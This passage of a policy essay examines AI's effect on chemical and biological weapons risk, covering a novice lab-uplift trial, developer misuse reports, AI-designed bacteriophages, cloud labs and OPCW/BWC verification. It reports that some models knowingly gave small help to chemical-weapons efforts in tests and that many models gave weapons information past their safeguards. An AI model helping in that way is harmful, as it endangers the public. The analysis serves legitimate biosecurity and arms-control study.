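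The case also shows that a clumsy programme can leave many traces. The cult avoided legitimate sources of bacteria, apparently because it feared that investigators could trace the purchase. When police arrested three leaders over a land fraud in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. Later, neighbours complained about a foul smell and a jelly-like substance that rained down near one of its buildings. Police took samples, but no one tested them until after the Tokyo subway attack. Danzig's team judged the police "remarkably lax", though even their occasional attention made the cult shelve its programmes several times. Better detection equipment would not have solved the problem, because the authorities already had evidence of production and did not act on it.

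### What the laboratory trial measured

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other resources, such as the internet. Many studies ask models exam questions or ask people to write plans, which cannot show whether anyone could carry out the plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how novices performed in a real laboratory.

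The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading chatbots of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, over 39 four-hour sessions in eight weeks. The staff told them what to achieve but not how. The chatbots ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. The people who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

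The trial's main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent), which is not a significant difference. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27 percent of people with chatbots to succeed and 12 percent of those without.

Other measures favoured the chatbots. The group that had them did better in four of the five tasks. Its advantage came closest to statistical significance in cell culture, where 68.8 percent kept their cells alive, against 55.3 percent of the other group. When Hong and colleagues broke the work into 22 smaller steps, the chatbot group had a higher completion rate in 21 of them. They also combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that chatbots multiply a novice's chance of success in a typical task by about 1.4.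 The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with chatbots moderately reducing that chance or more than doubling it. The estimated probability of some benefit was about 86 percent.

This trial is evidence against the claim that anyone with a mid-2025 chatbot could work like a trained virologist, but it does not prove that chatbots give no uplift. So few people finished that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. This fits the idea of tacit knowledge, since a video shows what the hands should be doing. Chatbot users became less convinced over the weeks that the chatbots were helping them.

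The result could overstate or understate the risk. Participants received a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which a private attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. But companies have since released much stronger models, users are learning to get more out of them, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case. The trial also covered only novices. A trained biologist can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, and so may gain more from the same model.

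### What developers report about newer models

Much of the evidence about the models of 2026 comes from the companies that sell them. Anthropic uses two thresholds. CB-1 concerns help with known chemical or biological weapons, the first threat in Anthropic's risk report, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on stronger protections as a precaution because the model's test results had improved enough that it could no longer rule out the danger.

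Anthropic has since become more concerned. Its tests showed clearly that its 2025 models could not give meaningful help to a sophisticated user doing dangerous biological research. Anthropic says it can no longer give that assurance for its current models, and it has restricted a wide range of biological questions on Claude Fable 5. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, which Anthropic itself set. A model can thus give a capable group substantial help and still fall below the threshold.

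A model's willingness to help is separate from its ability. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had, in some new tests, knowingly given small amounts of support to efforts to develop chemical weapons, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). Bergen cites a study by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, which put questions about weapons of mass destruction to 27 models. It found that 15 gave information beyond what was publicly available, and that a third gave "real assistance" with making a weapon or planning an attack. The safeguards performed poorly, but the study assessed only written answers, and the Boston trial suggests that people often cannot turn good answers into laboratory results.

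Bergen believes the present alarm differs from the exaggerated fears before the Iraq war because the heads of AI companies, not politicians, are raising it. This is a weak argument, since those companies gain when people think their products are powerful. The National (2026) reports accusations that they spread panic for that reason. Their warnings still have some value, because the companies also lose paying scientists when they restrict biological questions. But the warnings need outside checking, and repeating the Boston trial with current models would be more informative than further statements from executives.

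### From a computer design to a working agent

The best-known demonstration that AI can design dangerous molecules is still the Collaborations Pharmaceuticals experiment, published in 2022, in which a drug-discovery model listed toxic candidates within hours. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes it as a thought experiment that became a computational proof, and as a "wake-up call" for companies that had not thought about misuse.

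It did serve that purpose, but the list contained only predictions. Bergen repeats the terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin's objection that a list of chemicals does not show that anyone could synthesise them or that they would be stable and effective. Drug companies use the same methods and find very few usable compounds among millions. A shortage of sufficiently poisonous molecules was also not what held back past weapons programmes. New molecules would cause more trouble for officials who control chemicals by listing them.

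The more recent reports of AI-designed viruses concern physical objects. Two waves of news coverage describe the same research, though they can look like two breakthroughs. Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* covered a preprint of 17 September 2025, before peer review. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026), the reviewed version, appeared in the journal Science on 6 August 2026. Bergen takes the August publication to be the announcement of the discovery.

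King and colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute in California used Evo 1 and Evo 2, models that learn patterns in DNA much as chatbots learn patterns in text. They started from a small, well-studied bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria, and used the models to generate complete genomes related to it. According to CAS, a scientific information service, they built nearly 300 of the designs and obtained 16 working viruses. Drug Target Review reports that the 16 differed substantially and that some performed as well as natural relatives. Mixtures of them overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus, which makes the method promising for medicine.

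The work shows that an AI model can write an entire working genome, where earlier systems mostly designed single genes and proteins. The models worked from a natural template, people built and tested the results, and the great majority of the designs failed, so Bergen goes too far when he says that AI can now make viruses entirely from scratch. None of the 16 that worked can infect a human, and the experiment does not establish how well the method would work for viruses that can. CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards* (2026) quotes the inventors' view that such work on viruses of humans, animals or plants "should not be pursued".

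The failed designs may be of most interest for verification (collecting and judging evidence on whether a state keeps its obligations). Design has become easier to hide, but testing still requires a site and staff. CAS points out that as genomes get longer, the number of designs a team must build and screen rises far faster than the computing needed to generate them. Better models could raise the success rate, but until they do, a programme seeking a new virus would have to make and test a great many candidates. For a dangerous human or animal virus, it would also need secure containment and probably live animals.

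### Whether automation can replace skill

AI could make tacit knowledge less important by putting more of it into words and pictures. A model that examines a photograph of a failed experiment and suggests the cause does part of a supervisor's job. Harvard's Belfer Center argues that AI can already substitute for some knowledge that once took decades of experience. The Boston trial gives only limited support to that claim for mid-2025 models, especially since 40 percent of the participants with chatbots never uploaded a picture.

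Robots could also do the manual work. If a robot can measure liquids precisely and keep its equipment sterile, its customer does not need the hands-on skill to do so. CNAS (2024) warned that advanced automated laboratories could make it easier for nonspecialists to produce biological agents, depending on the safety mechanisms the laboratories adopt. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, treats cloud laboratories as a new kind of actor that existing export controls do not fit well. Those controls developed around goods and know-how that cross borders, while a cloud laboratory lets foreign customers use equipment without moving it across a border.

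The size of the industry affects how serious this is. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by a biosecurity researcher, refers readers to a study by the research organisation RAND and objects to claims that such laboratories are already numerous. It argues that exaggerating the danger wastes scarce attention and alienates potential allies. The number of laboratories also matters because governments can reach agreement with a handful of operators much more easily than they can supervise hundreds.

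Weapons work would also be hard to hide in a commercial cloud laboratory. The operator knows who pays, what the customer has ordered and which materials arrive, and any dangerous product would have to leave the building. The operator can refuse a job or report it. Automation would be much more worrying if private buyers could own similarly capable equipment cheaply, because they would then need neither a skilled worker nor an outside operator who might notice something.

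### What an AI company can see

Anthropic's report on misuse contains the most detailed public account so far of what an AI company observes in biology. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before. The report describes five cases. In one, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. In another, a researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters restricted this person to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company estimates that they gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

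The other three cases went further. In one, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a state-linked laboratory's complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. In the other two, researchers on state programmes used Claude to study or redesign venoms and toxins, largely with medical aims. One of these researchers told it to keep the substances' identity vague in progress reports.

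Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* gives a stronger impression than these cases support. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. Its filters did little to impede the toxin work because Anthropic designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, not to judge experts' research on new compounds. The company banned the accounts it found, some because the users were in countries where it does not offer its service. It also searched 30 days of activity by institutions linked to hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

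Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and in several cases the agents, to protect people who may have done nothing wrong. That is defensible, but readers must rely on the company's interpretation. Whether research breaks the Biological Weapons Convention depends on its purpose, which a chat record may not show. Anthropic itself gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet organisation with thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

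Even so, the cases show that a private company can see things that treaty bodies and many governments cannot, including early research plans and a scientist's instruction to obscure a report. This kind of evidence did not exist when states negotiated the conventions. It covers only people who use a hosted model whose owner keeps and reviews records. When someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine, its developer cannot see how it is used.

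### Where the work still has to pass

The intent to make chemical or biological weapons has always been widely dispersed, and the ability to design them is becoming so too. Many people can use a capable model, and files cross borders without going through customs. The few companies that run the most powerful hosted models can watch for misuse, but this control is limited because people can use less capable or less guarded models, which are improving.

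Only some acquisition can be observed. Custom DNA, some chemical precursors and specialised equipment come from a limited number of suppliers, who can check orders and customers. Attackers can get crude poisons without them. Insurgents in Iraq used chlorine, which water treatment plants need, and several would-be attackers have tried to make ricin from castor beans. Bergen reports that the CIA officer who led the operations against the chlorine bombs said people were dying from the blasts, not the chlorine. None of the three ricin plotters Bergen describes managed to use the poison.

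Production is the hardest stage to carry out without a physical site, though the size of the site varies. Making a small quantity of a chemical may require only a small room. Work on a dangerous virus requires containment and trained staff, and comparatively few places have both. The Belfer Center lists laboratories, skilled people, specialised equipment, DNA suppliers and experimental testing as barriers that still matter but are weakening. Delivery can happen anywhere, and evidence found at that stage may come too late to prevent harm. It may also be ambiguous, since a deliberate release of a disease that already circulates in nature can look like an ordinary outbreak.

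These chokepoints constrain private groups much more than governments. A state can train its own scientists, run its own models and make its own DNA, so it does not need outside suppliers. It can also put the work in a laboratory with a genuine medical purpose. Other states can still examine the laboratory and the people in it, but only if they know of the site and have a right to ask about it.

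## Declarations and inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives member states the right to check each other's compliance and provides inspectors to do it. Members declare their chemical weapons, and the factories that handle chemicals of concern, to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors compare the declarations with what they find.

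The declaration and inspection system has worked best for the weapons themselves. Eight member states declared stockpiles, and inspectors stayed at the destruction plants while they operated. In 2023 the OPCW confirmed that all declared stocks, 72,304 tonnes in total, had been destroyed, according to a 2026 article on the organisation's new head in The Insider, a Russian news outlet. The United States finished last, eleven years after the convention's final deadline.

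Munitions that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War are counted separately. By the end of January 2026, Japan had reported destroying 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items, or about 86 percent, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The director-general told members not to call the destruction period over until the remaining items were also destroyed.

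Most routine inspections now take place in the chemical industry. Inspectors at destruction plants watched known weapons being destroyed, whereas inspectors in industry check that weapons are absent from thousands of sites that have legitimate reasons to handle dangerous chemicals.

### What states have to declare

The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how useful they are for weapons and how much industry needs them. The schedules run from warfare agents to bulk industrial chemicals. A further category covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, because some of these plants have equipment that could also make weapons.

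| Category | What it covers | When a state must declare a site | When routine inspection applies | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Agents such as sarin, VX and ricin, and some close precursors, with little or no peaceful use | Over 100 grams a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals, or any production for protective purposes | All declared facilities | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Toxic chemicals and precursors with limited commercial uses | Over 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Over ten times the declaration threshold | 49 |
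| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene and hydrogen cyanide | Over 30 tonnes a year of one chemical | Over 200 tonnes a year | 10 |
| Other chemical production facilities | Plants making unlisted organic chemicals | Over 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes of a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Over 200 tonnes a year | 130 |

The Convention also limits each state to a total of one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes, such as testing protective equipment.

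These thresholds suit a treaty meant to stop governments from building arsenals. An army needs tonnes of an agent, and a plant that can make that much is hard to overlook. Most of the thresholds are far too high to detect the small quantities a poisoner needs.

Each member sets up a national authority, usually an office in a ministry, which collects figures from companies and sends them to the OPCW. For Schedules 2 and 3, the authority reports past activity within 90 days of the end of the year and planned activity at least 60 days before the next year begins. How well the system works depends on national officials knowing which companies operate in their country and what they make. A state may omit a plant to hide something, or because no official asked the owner about it.

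### How inspectors choose and check a plant

Roughly 5,000 industrial sites are open to routine inspection, most of them in the table's last category. In 2025 inspectors carried out 200 inspections in 39 countries, reaching about 4 percent of the sites. The OPCW planned 210 inspections for 2026, but warned that travel costs, insecurity and restrictions in several countries might prevent it from completing them. In a November 2026 statement issued by its Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, Britain welcomed a revised budget that pays for a "return" to 241 inspections in 2027.

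Inspectors visit some types of site more often than others. They reach a large share of the Schedule 1 facilities every year because there are fewer than 30. They visit Schedule 2 plants more often if they judge them to pose a higher risk. Software picks the Schedule 3 and other plants at random, with weights for geography and for what the OPCW knows about each site. The convention also lets members propose which of the other plants to visit, but they have never agreed on a procedure for doing so.

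A Schedule 2 plant gets at least 48 hours' notice of an inspection, which can last up to four days. Schedule 3 and other plants get 120 hours' notice, and the inspection normally lasts one day. Inspectors listen to a briefing, tour the plant, review production records and check that the equipment and quantities match the declaration. They look especially for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals.

Inspectors can also take samples and analyse them on site with portable instruments that separate a mixture and identify its parts. Because companies worry about losing trade secrets, inspectors can set the software to report only chemicals in the OPCW's database, so an agent missing from the database may not show up. If doubts remain at a Schedule 3 or other plant, the team needs the host government's agreement to send samples to an outside laboratory.

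### The chance of catching a violation

A rough estimate of what routine inspection achieves multiplies the chance that the state has declared the site, the chance that inspectors visit it in a given year, and the chance that they find the breach when they do. Suppose a state makes a banned agent at a declared plant, so that the first chance is 1. With 241 inspections and about 5,000 sites, the second is about 0.05. Suppose also that inspectors would find the breach in four visits out of five, which is a guess. Then:

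1 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04

The chance of detection is 4 percent a year. The chance of escaping ten years running is 0.96 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.66, which leaves about a 34 percent chance of detection at some point in the decade. The result varies a good deal with how often inspectors come:

| Type of site | Chance of a visit in a year | Detection in one year | Detection within ten years |
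|---|---|---|---|
| Declared, visited about every four years | 0.25 | 20% | 89% |
| Declared, visited at the average rate | 0.05 | 4% | 34% |
| Declared, low priority | 0.03 | 2.4% | 22% |
| Undeclared | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The first row roughly matches how often inspectors visit the more sensitive Schedule 2 plants, and the third how often they visit ordinary plants. Increasing inspections from 200 to 241 a year raises the ten-year average only from about 28 to 33 percent, so the budget dispute matters less than it may seem.

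The figure of 0.8 is high for a one-day visit announced five days ahead. At 0.2, the yearly chance of detection falls to 1 percent and the ten-year chance to just under 10 percent. The calculation also treats each year as independent, but a deception that works once will probably work again, so the real ten-year chance of catching a careful violator is lower.

The biggest problem with declarations is that the violator chooses which sites to list, and a government that wants a secret weapon has an obvious reason to leave a site out. Syria did this for years. The OPCW now counts more than 100 locations that may have been involved in the old programme, and its staff found a large quantity of undeclared weapons in May 2026 with the new government's help, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

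Routine inspection still has value. If it makes a government keep a weapons programme out of its declared factories, the programme cannot use the staff, equipment and cover of the existing chemical industry. The government then has to build and supply a separate site, which costs more and gives foreign intelligence services more to notice. A 4 percent yearly risk may also be enough to deter a company with a legitimate business to lose, but it would do little to deter a government already under sanctions.

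These declarations and inspections do little about a private attacker. The last row of the table covers small workshops that no official knows about, and finding those is a job for the police.

### Clarification and challenge inspection

The convention relies on other members to raise concerns about a state's undeclared sites. Under Article IX, a state with doubts about another can ask it directly for an explanation, which it must give within ten days. The requesting state can also go through the Executive Council, the OPCW's 41-state governing body, which forwards the request within 24 hours and can ask the director-general to set up a group of experts. If the doubts last more than 60 days, the requesting state can ask for a special session of all the members.

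The procedure takes little effort and lets an honest government clear up a mistake, but a dishonest one can answer promptly without saying anything useful. It also relies on governments to start it. When members exchanged accusations over the alleged use of chemical weapons in Sudan, the director-general reminded them that his staff had no authority to act on their own in such a case and that the matter was for the states and the Council, according to the OPCW statement.

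Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the other member has no right to refuse. The Council can stop it only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The inspected state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, but it can then take several days to let the team into the site.

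No state has ever asked for one. This isn't for lack of suspicion: the United States has for years publicly accused Russia and Iran of failing to declare everything they should. Several reasons probably work together:

- An accuser that finds nothing is embarrassed, and the accused can claim that the OPCW has cleared it.
- A convincing request may reveal what an intelligence service knows, and how it found out.
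- The accused can demand an inspection in return, at a site the accuser would rather keep private.
- Governments have had gentler options, such as asking OPCW experts to visit at the invitation of the state concerned. Britain did this after the Salisbury attack.

Disuse also makes challenge inspections harder to request. The negotiators hoped these inspections would become a normal way of settling doubts, but after 29 years without a request, the first would look like an extremely serious accusation.

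Detecting a violation at an undeclared site requires an intelligence service, defector or journalist to notice the site, a government to request an inspection, and inspectors to find proof. If the chances of these steps in a given year were, to invent some numbers, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, the overall chance of detection would be 5 percent, slightly higher than for an average declared plant. In practice, governments have not requested such inspections, so the chance of detection by this route has been zero. Governments can still act on intelligence without an inspection, through sanctions or diplomacy, but other states then have to take the accuser's word, which they have had less reason to do since the false claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

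Even a challenge inspection would be a poor tool for investigating software. The rules on "managed access" let the host protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons by covering equipment, removing papers and logging off computers. The host can also ask the team to limit its chemical analysis to listed chemicals and their breakdown products. It must still make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying, and inspectors can report that it did not. But the negotiators had in mind sites that contain chemicals, and inspectors cannot take chemical samples from a design stored on a server.

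### How the lists fall behind

The Novichok nerve agents show how slowly the schedules can change. Soviet chemists developed them from the 1970s, and a Russian scientist, Vil Mirzayanov, made their existence public in the early 1990s, before the convention came into force. Some governments preferred not to draw attention to the chemistry, and members did not list the agents. In November 2019, after the Novichok attack in Salisbury in March 2018, members agreed to add the Novichok families to Schedule 1, based on a joint proposal from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and another from Russia. The change, the first ever made to the schedules, took effect in June 2020, more than 25 years after the first public reports of the agents.

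Under the general purpose criterion, using a Novichok as a weapon was illegal even before the agents were listed. Listing them changed what states had to declare and what inspectors could look for, imposed the strict limits of Schedule 1, and gave laboratories and customs officers a specific name to check against. The convention's routine checks, unlike its ban on weapons, depend heavily on lists, and nobody can routinely check what a chemical is intended for.

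A more recent case involves a substance that is still unlisted. In February 2026 five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine. The toxin comes from a South American frog, and chemists have been able to make it since the 1990s, when researchers hoped to turn it into a painkiller. They gave up because a useful dose was too close to a dangerous one. The OPCW says it is more toxic than VX. The director-general confirmed to the five governments that the convention covers such use of the toxin. But the evidence came from samples of Navalny's remains that the governments had analysed themselves, and routine inspections had no reason to look for epibatidine.

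AI could worsen the lag in listing new chemicals, because it speeds up the search for them while the listing procedure stays the same. A schedule entry can cover a whole family of related chemicals, as the Novichok entries do, but someone first has to identify the family. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the report of an expert working group, estimates that thousands of potential relatives of known agents may be similarly lethal and fall outside present controls. It recommends that the OPCW itself use AI to explore these chemicals and find the gaps in the controls first.

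Cataloguing unlisted agents is sensible, but the catalogue would be dangerous if it leaked. The OPCW would have to keep it secret, and it already faces cyberattacks aimed at its confidential files. But members can add a chemical to the schedules only by publishing it. A better use of the catalogue may be to prepare detectors and laboratories for these agents without naming them publicly.

### What the working group on AI found

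The director-general set up the working group under the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. It had 15 members from 14 member states, and its mandate ran for the calendar year 2025. The group met in The Hague and Shanghai and heard 26 presentations. It published its report in March 2026, with 16 recommendations on outreach, verification, OPCW staff, help for member states and monitoring the technology.

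Someone could in principle use an AI tool to plan the synthesis of a molecule and then have a cloud laboratory carry it out, without handling chemicals or equipment. The OPCW group concludes that monitoring purchases may then give "only a partial picture".

The chemicals still have to reach the laboratory, which leaves a trail of purchases, but the trail leads to a company that buys supplies for many customers at once. To connect an order with a person, an investigator needs the laboratory's own records of who requested what. The group therefore stresses controls inside the digital systems: checks on who has access, logs of what users do, and screening of the jobs they submit.

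According to OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025), members working on the subject agreed at the group's last full meeting that making and handling toxic chemicals still takes a good deal of human expertise and intervention, for reasons of cost, safety and scale. They thought this limited the present risk of misuse. The final report puts more weight on where the technology is heading, as commercial equipment becomes easier to buy and run remotely. That emphasis is reasonable in a document meant to guide policy for some years, but it is not evidence that remote weapon-making already works.

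### Warning signs and a list of vendors

One recommendation is a list of warning signs to help national authorities recognise misuse. The group suggests starting with four: acquiring or making toxic chemicals without a legitimate context, unusual patterns of queries on synthesis-planning platforms, anonymous access for sensitive queries, and rapid work on new precursors with no clear reason. Experts from member states would refine the list at workshops.

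Legitimate chemists also do most of these things. Toxicologists study poisons, and drug companies work quickly on new molecules and hide their interest from competitors. If a platform had a million users, ten of them malicious, and a warning sign caught nine of the ten but also flagged 1 percent of everyone else, it would flag about 10,000 innocent people along with the nine. Fewer than one alert in a thousand would be correct. A combination of signs would do better, and a human reviewer could dismiss many alerts quickly, but the signs can at best show where to look.

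A national authority would learn of suspicious queries only if the company running the platform reported them or the law let officials ask for them. A list sent only to governments would not reach the people best placed to use it.

The group also recommends that the OPCW keep an up-to-date list of companies and projects that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, with special attention to those open to the public without checks on users. The OPCW would contact the providers, explain the convention and encourage safeguards such as verifying users' identities, filtering out requests for prohibited chemicals and testing models for dangerous abilities before release.

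This is probably the most useful of the outreach proposals. Many developers of chemistry software may never have considered that the convention concerns them, and a call from the OPCW takes little effort. It would work best with companies that host their own tools and can change them. Talking to the developers of an open-source tool may influence the next version, but copies already in use would remain unchanged. The OPCW would also need to be careful with the list, since a public version would help people find tools without safeguards.

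### AI for the inspectors

The group is more convincing on the OPCW's own work. Declarations arrive in several languages and formats, and the group wants an AI system to digitise old and new ones, translate them, extract the figures and store them in a secure, searchable database. Experts would check and approve every record.

With the declarations in that form, software could look for inconsistencies that a person would easily miss, such as a plant whose output jumps without explanation, or exports that one state reports and the receiving state does not. Most of these would be clerical errors, and discrepancies in trade figures are an old problem at the OPCW. But sorting the declarations better would help inspectors choose which plants to visit. In the calculation above, it would raise the second probability for the suspicious sites without adding inspections.

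The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, already does some of this. Paul Schneeweiss of the IAEA told the group that his agency uses AI to help enter paper reports, to translate and sort open sources, and to answer staff questions through a chatbot on its own secure computers. It is also developing tools to spot changes in satellite images. According to the OPCW summary, he thought AI was better suited to speeding up easy tasks than to doing things beyond human ability.

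Satellite images and other open sources can reveal information about undeclared sites, and the working group wants the OPCW to consider using them. But an image alone would not confirm what a suspicious building is used for. OPCW staff could inspect the building only if the host state invited them or another member requested a challenge inspection, which no state has done.

### What the OPCW has adopted

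The working group's report had no official force when it appeared. The Scientific Advisory Board still had to adopt it, the director-general had to endorse it, and the member states would have to decide on any change to their obligations. In their presentation of the results, *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, Hotchkiss and Mousannif describe the group's work as purely scientific and technical, with political questions left to the director-general and the member states.

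The OPCW's practical steps have mostly been small, and several came before the report. In 2025 it introduced an AI-supported system that scans scientific publications, patents and news for relevant technology. It also selected four research projects on using AI for chemical identification and forensics, according to the OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025). The workshop, held in Shanghai with 39 participants from 28 member states, was the OPCW's first AI training programme for governments. Staff planned to hold it annually and were also studying whether AI could help review draft national laws. By March 2026 the OPCW had created a post for an AI adviser, which Germany welcomed in *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski* (2026).

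In the autumn of 2026 the Executive Council unanimously agreed to strengthen the OPCW's capacity to analyse toxins from living organisms. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office said the draft decision provided for a network of laboratories. Although the decision has nothing to do with AI, it may help detect new agents as much as decisions that do. If another case like Navalny's arises, the OPCW should be able to help identify the poison sooner.

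### Outreach without authority

The working group acknowledges in its report that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. It suggests that the organisation instead take part in other bodies' discussions and perhaps contribute to certification standards for AI tools in chemistry. The OPCW could ask a vendor to screen its users, but if the vendor refused, the OPCW could only tell the government concerned.

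The OPCW would be an odd choice as an international inspector of dangerous AI models. Its expertise is in chemistry, its inspectors' rights cover places and substances, and its budget barely covers the industrial visits it already plans. Its members have never agreed on how to nominate factories for inspection, so they are unlikely to let it examine their companies' most valuable software. The OPCW can do outreach now, and voluntary safeguards at a few widely used platforms would be a real gain, although only against people who use those platforms.

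Members could go further without giving the OPCW any power over models. The British government wants "substantial reform" of verification at the 2028 review conference, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero. Members could agree to declare every cloud laboratory that offers chemical synthesis, however small the quantities it makes, and to let inspectors check its records of customers and orders. The working group cites a RAND study that found only 15 organisations running cloud laboratories of any kind, so the extra work would be slight compared with that for the 5,000 existing sites. Operators would object to showing outsiders their customers' research, and a state could still fail to declare a laboratory of its own. But the OPCW already knows how to inspect identified buildings that contain chemicals.

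## The Biological Weapons Convention and its search for verification

A chemical inspector at a known facility can check whether the volume of its tanks is consistent with the state's declared production in tonnes. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectors, and its members have argued since the early 1990s about whether similar inspections could work for living organisms.

### Why the chemical model does not fit

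Routine inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention mostly starts above a threshold measured in tonnes. No such threshold would work for a living agent, because a small amount can be grown into a large one. A bacterial culture that doubles every half hour grows about a millionfold in ten hours. A state could keep a few sealed vials, destroy everything else before a visit and grow a new supply afterwards, so inspectors who counted its stock would learn little about what it could have a month later.

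The equipment isn't distinctive either, since vaccine plants, breweries and enzyme factories all grow microbes in similar vessels. Around 2000, the Pentagon had a team build a small plant in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment to see whether anyone would notice the purchases. According to published accounts, nobody did. The plant made only harmless bacteria.

Samples also prove less about biological weapons than about chemical ones. Inspectors who found a nerve agent in a pesticide factory would have reason to demand an explanation, but anthrax bacteria live in the soil of many countries, and hospitals and veterinary laboratories routinely handle dangerous germs. Permitted research on vaccines and other defences often requires the same agent that an attacker would use. A list of human diseases would not be enough either. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention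 to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures must also cover threats to agriculture and materiel.

A biological weapons inspector therefore has to judge a plant's purpose from circumstances, such as whether its size fits its stated job, who pays for it and why parts of it are secret. This evidence can be disputed, but a large programme produces a lot of it.

### What the Soviet Union hid

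The Soviet Union helped write the BWC and joined Britain and the United States in keeping its official text. Soon after signing it in 1972, Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons programme. They set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, which hid much of the work among genuine medical research. By most accounts, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons.

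Outsiders had one important clue, an anthrax outbreak in April 1979 in the city of Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found this credible. The United States asked for an explanation but had no right to inspect the site. It could have complained to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. An American-led team then found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the day of the leak. The team documented at least 66 deaths. New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*, published on the website of the former American official Christopher Ford, puts the toll at more than 100.

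Foreign governments learned the true size of the programme from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited several sites in January 1991. Their hosts obstructed them, but they saw enough to conclude that the programme was offensive. Russia agreed to further visits in 1992, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years, and foreign experts never got into the main military laboratories. According to New Paradigms Forum, Russia has never properly declared the programme's end, and Vladimir Putin has gone back to denying that it existed.

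People have used this history to argue both that biological verification is essential and that it is hopeless. The 1991 visits suggest that trained people can recognise a programme of this size if they get inside and know where to look. The BWC gave no one a right of entry, and the visitors knew where to look only because of a defector. A programme in a single laboratory would be much harder to recognise, and the Soviet case offers little guidance on that.

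### Yearly reports that no one checks

In 1986, partly because of the suspicions over Sverdlovsk, the BWC's members agreed to exchange yearly reports, which they call confidence-building measures. Governments use standard forms to describe their high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants.

Many governments do not take part. Smith and colleagues give the following figures for the 189 parties:

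| Record of reporting | States | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Every year since 2020 | 60 | 32% |
| At least once since 2020, but not every year | 76 | 40% |
| Only before 2020 | 18 | 9.5% |
| Never, as of mid-2025 | 35 | 19% |

Smith and colleagues attribute the gaps mainly to a shortage of staff and continuity, and less to political resistance. The official who compiles the report often has to collect information from ministries of health, agriculture, defence and the interior, without authority over any of them. This explanation fits small states well, and training or better software could help them.

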